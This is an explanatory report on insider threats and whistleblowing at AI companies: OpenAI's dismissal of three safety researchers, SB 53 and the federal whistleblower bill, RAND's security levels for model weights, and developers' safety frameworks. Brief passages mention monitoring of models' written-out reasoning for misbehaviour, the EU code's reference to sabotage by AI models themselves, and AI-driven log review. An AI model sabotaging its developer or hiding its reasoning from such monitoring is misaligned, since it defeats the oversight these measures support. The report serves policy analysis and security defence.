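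### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell a leak from legitimate contact with outsiders. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang had worked on keeping AI systems open to inspection. Many current models write out their reasoning on an internal scratchpad, which researchers read for signs of misbehaviour, and the three worried about new designs that would write down less of it.

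The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni wrote a similar one inside OpenAI. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt before he shared a version without company secrets. Korbak worked with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help, and Korbak says he and Greenblatt communicated through OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

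On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI opened a leak investigation, and its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to auto-delete. OpenAI dismissed all three about a week later, on 1 October according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

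OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information. Its first statement, reported in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, mentioned a pattern of misconduct in how they handled company research. Its research leaders later wrote that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their public letter. The leaders added that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns and would "continue to be extremely forgiving of our team making good-faith mistakes", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

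The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say they never received a written explanation. Korbak says OpenAI told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. According to the letter, Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it (Global News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential.

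Wang's case seems different. She says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and she later opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem. If Wang is right, the company could have prevented the incident by applying least privilege and removing her access when she asked.

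OpenAI has not published what information it thinks was shared, who received it or which rule the sharing broke. Information Age, citing the BBC, reports that some of the information was an outside organisation's analysis of OpenAI's models, which doesn't obviously match a leak about Astra's design. The scope of Balesni's authorisation isn't public either. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone allowed to talk to an outsider can still use the wrong channel or share too much.

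OpenAI had a reasonable interest in tracing the leak, because rivals would value the design of its models. Deleted messages also make it harder for anyone to establish what happened, including staff who want to clear themselves. But they are weak evidence of leaking, since Korbak calls deleting messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. If, say, 80% of leakers and 40% of innocent colleagues deleted messages, finding that an employee had done so would only double the odds of guilt, raising an 8% chance to about 15%. OpenAI may well have had much stronger evidence, and its suspects probably started with higher odds because it was choosing among people close to the information.

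The dismissals may have frightened other staff, whichever account is right. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. He has a stake in the dispute, and nobody has published a survey of staff. Without stated reasons for the dismissals, though, a colleague who works with outside testers can't tell which behaviour to avoid.

Twenty House Democrats, led by Representative Greg Casar, took up the case in a letter to OpenAI on 29 October. They call the three "apparent whistleblowers", ask the company to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information, and set 11 groups of questions for it to answer by 13 November. Constantin reports that they also ask what the three shared and with whom. The lawmakers complain that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter left out employees' warnings about monitoring before the Hugging Face attack.

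The researchers had also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to pull back from outside oversight. It had not done so by late October, when the company said it had run a pilot in which METR and Redwood staff assessed its safety systems from the inside. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

### What the law protects

Ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report lawbreaking. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that this leaves a gap for people who report dangers that are not yet illegal. It cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

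California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, fills part of the gap for companies that train the largest AI models. Congress is considering a broader bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

| | SB 53 (in force) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who it covers | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, and independent contractors |
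| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself | Security lapses that could let somebody acquire AI technology, breaches of federal law, and failures to respond to a specific danger |
| Who can receive the report | California's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with authority to investigate | Outside the company: regulators, law enforcement and members of Congress |
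| What a successful employee can get | A court order against the retaliation, and legal fees | Reinstatement and double back pay |

SB 53 also requires the biggest developers to offer an anonymous internal channel and to send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. The law's rule on proof may matter most. An employee has to show that the report contributed to the punishment, and the company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway. This helps when a company dismisses someone soon after a complaint and gives another reason. Sayidali and colleagues describe such a case at OpenAI, which dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies.

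A court might well count the three researchers as covered employees under SB 53, and the law could protect their warnings to executives if they reasonably believed the danger was specific and substantial. It would not protect them for sending material to METR or Redwood, because its list of recipients does not include private safety organisations. It also gives little protection to an engineer who reports that 12 people share a key to the model weights, unless she can link the key to a catastrophe or a breach of the act.

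The federal bill would cover her more clearly. U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* defines a security vulnerability as any lapse that could let somebody acquire the technology "by theft or other means". Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains that she would have to prove only that she acted in good faith, not that anybody broke the law. The bill would also stop companies from using contracts to make staff give up these rights, according to congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

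A bipartisan group of senators introduced the bill on 15 May 2025. Senator Chuck Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, and the bill's bipartisan support makes a new version fairly likely.

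The federal FRONTIER Act, a bill on the safety of the most powerful models, could also affect SB 53. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill would have moved state laws like California's to the federal level. The bill's Democratic co-author is now rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The effect on SB 53's staff protections will depend on the final wording.

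### A leak, a report or a mistake?

A company policy can go further than the law. It should rely mainly on facts an investigator can check, such as what information moved, who received it and whether the employee reported it. Intent matters, but it is much harder to prove. For the company with the customer-support assistant, the policy might look like this.

| What happened | Example | What the company does |
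| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest mistake | The data scientist publishes a key and reports it within the hour | Cancels the key, thanks her and opens no disciplinary file |
| Approved sharing | She sends test results to a contracted assessor through the agreed system | Nothing |
| Right recipient, wrong channel | She answers the assessor's question on Signal | Moves the conversation to the agreed system and explains the rule, with a written warning if it happens again |
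| Protected report | She tells the attorney general that managers hid a dangerous test result | Investigates the danger and makes no attempt to identify or punish her |
| Leak | She sends model designs to a rival | Investigates, and may dismiss her with written reasons |

The third row needs the most care, because a company that treats it as a leak will discourage staff from talking to assessors at all. Anthropic has set a clearer rule for METR, whose staff will get access to its systems much like an employee's. It told its own staff to share information with METR except in listed categories such as model architectures. A short list can't settle every case, but an employee can check it before sending something. Hindustan Times doesn't report how Anthropic would treat someone who misjudged a category.

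Giving documents to a journalist is harder to classify. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill includes the press among its outside recipients, and a company can reasonably forbid staff from giving documents to reporters. Staff are more likely to go to a reporter when their internal warnings go unanswered, so a company that wants fewer leaks should reply to those warnings, even when it rejects them.

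Whoever investigates a suspected leak should not report to any managers whom the suspect has criticised. If she raised a safety concern in the previous year, an outside lawyer or a board member could review the evidence before the company dismisses her. The review would delay some justified dismissals by a week or two, but the company can protect its data in the meantime by suspending her access on the first day.

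## What have AI companies promised, and what does the law require?

The largest AI companies have promised to protect their most capable models from theft, but the promises are weakest against skilled or state-backed insiders, who could do the most damage. Laws in California and New York require companies to explain how they manage the danger, but let each company decide how much protection is enough.

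### RAND's five security levels

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), for which RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts. RAND sorted attackers into five groups by their resources and described a security level (SL) meant to stop each group. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | What it assumes about insiders | Training and testing it adds |
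| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Trusts staff to keep sensitive data on company systems | A basic security course for new staff and a yearly internal review |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Leaves them out | Regular training for everyone, phishing drills and an outside penetration test |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Covers them, with an insider-threat programme and multi-party approval | Elite outside testers who also play insiders |
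| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Adds an advanced insider programme and occasional tests of employees' integrity | Repeated attempts to get the weights out |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Lets nobody near the stored weights unsupervised | A search for undiscovered flaws in the company's own systems |

SL1, the lowest level, bans shared accounts and passwords, so the team with 12 people on one key would struggle to meet it. SL2 adds an early form of role-specific training for staff whose configuration mistakes could expose the weights. It also requires companies to make reporting a lost device easy and free of blame.

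A company can reach SL2 without any plan for a hostile employee, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Some SL2 measures would still help against insiders, such as logging every use of the weights and keeping them off laptops. A statement that a company "meets SL2" is best read as a claim about protection against outside hackers.

SL3 limits insiders mainly by reducing the number of people who can reach the weights and controlling what those people can do. An engineer can run the model through a narrow program that returns answers without giving the engineer access to the file. This also hinders an outsider who has stolen the engineer's login. SL3 also requires two independent layers of security around the weights, so that one failure is not enough to lose them. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 eight.

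Model size also helps defenders, because the weights of a leading model fill terabytes. Copying two terabytes takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second. SL4 calls for hardware that limits how fast data can leave. An illustrative limit of 10 megabits per second would stretch the same copy to more than 18 days, giving colleagues far longer to notice. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them incredibly useful with little inconvenience, and others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

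The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to limit access to the low tens, while others said this was unnecessary or impractical. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, and others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND considers SL5 impossible at present. The levels are based on expert judgement, and nobody has measured how often companies at each level lose their weights.

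The security levels in RAND's 2024 framework also cover only model weights, so they leave out the chip and software designs that Linwei Ding took. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to the techniques and know-how behind better models. It lists 44 ways to steal them and sets out five parallel levels. These insights are harder to protect because an employee can give some of them away in a short conversation. The new levels describe what protection would take, but RAND does not tell companies which one to adopt. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* begins to turn the highest of the 2024 levels into detailed requirements for data centres.

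### The insiders Anthropic leaves out

Anthropic's main package of protections for dangerous models is called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company first applied it in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. It narrowed the package's security requirements that same month. According to Anthropic's change log (2026), the old wording excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the new wording excludes both sophisticated insiders and insiders whom a state has compromised. The requirements therefore no longer cover an unskilled employee working for a foreign government or a skilled employee acting alone.

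Anthropic called this a minor revision. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, objected at the time that the exclusion applied to any employee with access to systems that process the model weights. If he read it correctly, the standard left out the employees best placed to steal the weights.

The exclusion was still in place in February 2026. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) quotes Anthropic's risk report from that month, in which the company says that defending against sophisticated insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". This is at least candid, and it helps outsiders more than a vague promise to stop everyone would.

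The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July recommends a far higher standard for the whole industry. Once AI can do the work of a company's researchers or dramatically speed up progress, "even malicious employees" with the highest access should gain no significant help towards causing a catastrophe. This covers misuse inside the company as well as theft, and it applies to everybody up to the chief executive. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own.

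Anthropic's reason is that if a careful company pauses, less careful ones may set the pace. This is a serious argument against pausing but a weaker one against insider controls, because a company can require two people to approve access to its weights whatever its rivals do. Such controls do slow researchers down, so competition still matters, but much less than it does for a pause. Anthropic does promise that if it has clear evidence that it leads and that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

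Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by staff and AI systems. It describes such plans as public goals, not hard commitments.

An older Anthropic plan, from October 2024, has more detail on approvals and testing. An employee who needs the model weights would give a reason, confirm their identity with a hardware device and get a colleague's approval for temporary access. Anthropic also planned to teach staff about insider risk, plant fake weights as decoys and have testers simulate insiders. It called the list non-binding and said many of the measures already existed, without saying which.

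The policy provides for two limited outside checks. About once a year, a third party will review whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. This reviewer could confirm that a risk report came out on time, but would not test whether an engineer could copy the weights. Independent experts must also review a risk report if it covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that readers need to judge the risk. Otherwise, outside review of the reports is a goal rather than a requirement, unless Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, requests one. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally make the final decision.

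### Four other companies

The other large developers have published frameworks too. The table covers versions from 2025, and companies revise these documents often.

| Company | What it promised | Which insiders this leaves out or unsettled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Safeguards that withstand malicious people inside or outside the company | How skilled or well-placed an insider the safeguards must stop |
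| Google DeepMind | Security close to SL2 for models that could seriously help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research | Anyone who misuses access to a model in the SL2 group |
| Meta | Access for only a small number of experts to the most dangerous models, with security as far as is feasible and commercially practicable | Those experts themselves |
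| xAI | Security good enough to stop a motivated thief who is not working for a state | An employee whom a foreign government has recruited |

OpenAI's promise is the broadest. Delaney and colleagues quote the company as saying that safeguards must be robust to malicious actors "either internal or external". The promise is so general that it is hard to break, because it doesn't identify an attack that the safeguards have to defeat. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal advisory group reviews safeguards and the company's leaders make the decision.

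Google DeepMind's use of RAND's scale makes its promise easier to check. It also shows that a model that could help someone build a biological weapon would get a level of security that, according to RAND, does not cover insider threats. Google may well do more in practice, since its Binary Authorization system already limits what one engineer can run alone.

Meta's limit on the number of people with access is similar to a step that some of RAND's experts considered essential. Meta has also released the weights of many models for anyone to download, so theft of those models is irrelevant.

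### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53, which also protects some whistleblowers, makes promises like these more binding by requiring the biggest developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. It must also cover catastrophic risk "resulting from the internal use of its frontier models". New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has substantially identical text on frameworks, according to Delaney and colleagues.

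Internal use matters because companies use their most capable models before anyone else can. Anthropic staff had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before its announcement, and OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. Some employees work with versions that lack safety filters, so an insider could do harm without stealing anything.

Both laws require a company to review its safeguards when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The requirement for internal use could have helped with the kind of gap that Reuters' sources described in OpenAI's research tools. But the duty concerns models and catastrophic risks, so an unreviewed line in a customer-support prompt would almost certainly fall outside it.

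Neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. A company could publish a framework that excludes sophisticated insiders and comply by following it. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow its own framework, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise less. A company that pledges two approvals for every use of the weights risks a fine when an engineer skips one, and the risk is much lower if it pledges only "appropriate controls".

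SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Stealing model weights counts as such an incident only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury, so a developer might not have to report an employee who sold a copy to a rival.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about staff. It requires companies that sign it to "protect against insider threats", including sabotage by AI models themselves. Its measures include background checks on people who could access unreleased model weights, and training in how to recognise and report insider threats. Signatories must also describe all their security measures to the European AI Office, so a regulator can at least ask why a company's measures don't cover some insiders.

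The code is voluntary, though companies that don't sign must show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders is in slight tension with the code, which asks companies to include insiders among the threats they defend against. The exclusion may be compatible with the code if Anthropic defends against ordinary insiders and is open about the exclusion.

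The AI Act as adopted in 2024 also required companies that supply or use AI to give their staff a sufficient level of "AI literacy". In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this requirement with a duty on governments to encourage such training. Both versions concern understanding AI systems and their risks, so a course could satisfy either one without teaching a data scientist how to cancel a leaked key.

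### What outsiders can check

The *International AI Safety Report*, a review by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said in 2025 that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments". Its 2026 edition found that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary. More frameworks make it easier to compare companies' promises, but readers still learn little from them about whether the controls work.

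In a guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Delaney and colleagues propose a template that would reveal more. A company would tell regulators roughly how many employees and contractors can use each internal model, change it or access its weights, and how many can use versions without safety filters. It would also report security violations, how it vets staff, and the results of tests that simulate an insider working with a foreign intelligence service.

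Several of these figures would be hard to fake for long. If a company says that 40 people can access the model weights but its access system lists 900, an auditor can find the discrepancy in an afternoon. The template goes beyond what the law requires, so companies would have to adopt it voluntarily. The researchers also want the section on insiders to stay confidential, because a published list of controls would help anyone planning to evade them. Confidentiality is sensible here, but it leaves the public relying on regulators who may have few people able to judge what companies report.

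### Should governments vet AI staff?

An ordinary pre-employment check typically covers criminal records and past jobs. Gekker and colleagues propose adapting the much deeper checks that governments use for classified work. Investigators would look at a person's finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental-health treatment and social media, and a false answer could in some cases be a crime. The checks would continue after hiring, and different levels of clearance would give access to different systems.

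The argument for security clearances is based on the idea that AI companies now face the kinds of spies that target defence contractors. A commercial background check won't identify an engineer whose debts make her easy to bribe or whose relatives a foreign government can threaten. Clearances would also let companies receive classified warnings about how spies are recruiting their staff, which no private investigator can provide.

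The paper's examples support this less well than they first appear to. One is North Korean workers who used stolen identities to get technology jobs in the US. Thorough identity checks on new employees would stop much of that without anyone reading their medical histories. The other is Ding, who the paper says stole secrets for China's benefit, but his espionage convictions were later thrown out on that very point. He also began uploading files about three years after he joined Google, so a check at hiring might have found nothing. Repeated checks would have had a better chance.

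Security clearances also fail to stop some determined insiders. RAND's examples of human spying include Robert Hanssen of the FBI and Ana Montes of the Defense Intelligence Agency, who both spied for many years while holding high clearances. Delaney and colleagues accept that even world-class vetting would leave some risk, because foreign agents are hard to catch.

The experts behind the proposal ranked it tenth for cost-effectiveness and left it out of their ten most important priorities. Only 14 people took part in the workshop where the ideas were scored, and seven others judged how difficult each would be. Unlike some of the paper's other priorities, this one doesn't match what the writers' companies sell. The paper also cites RAND's 2024 report in support, but the two are not independent because Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav helped write both.

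Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that strict vetting can slow research, make a project depend on the few people who have clearance, and drive talented researchers elsewhere. Losing researchers is a serious risk because the field recruits worldwide and US security clearances normally require citizenship.

Questions about foreign relatives and travel also raise a problem of fairness, because they will flag immigrants far more often than other staff, and nearly all of those flagged will be innocent. The US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage, in 2022 after critics accused it of bias against researchers with ties to China. Asking about mental-health treatment could discourage people from seeking it, which might make the workplace less safe.

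Reducing access may do more than vetting. Suppose that 500 people can each copy the weights alone, and that each has an independent 0.1% chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. Vetting that halved each person's risk would lower this to about 22%, while cutting the group to 30 without vetting would lower it to about 3%. The 0.1% is invented and may be far too high, but the smaller group has the lower risk at any plausible rate. Requiring two people to approve each copy would reduce the risk further, because a thief would need an accomplice or a careless colleague.

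A company could combine the two by vetting only the 30. It could use the tailored investigation that Gekker and colleagues suggest, which borrows parts of the government process, such as a search for ties to foreign intelligence, without granting a formal clearance. They also recommend repeating the check when someone's access changes significantly. Vetting only the 30 would spare most staff the intrusive questions, and a researcher who didn't want to answer them could do other work. Companies would probably still need governments to run the intelligence searches, and an employee who failed one might never learn why, so she would need someone independent to hear an appeal.
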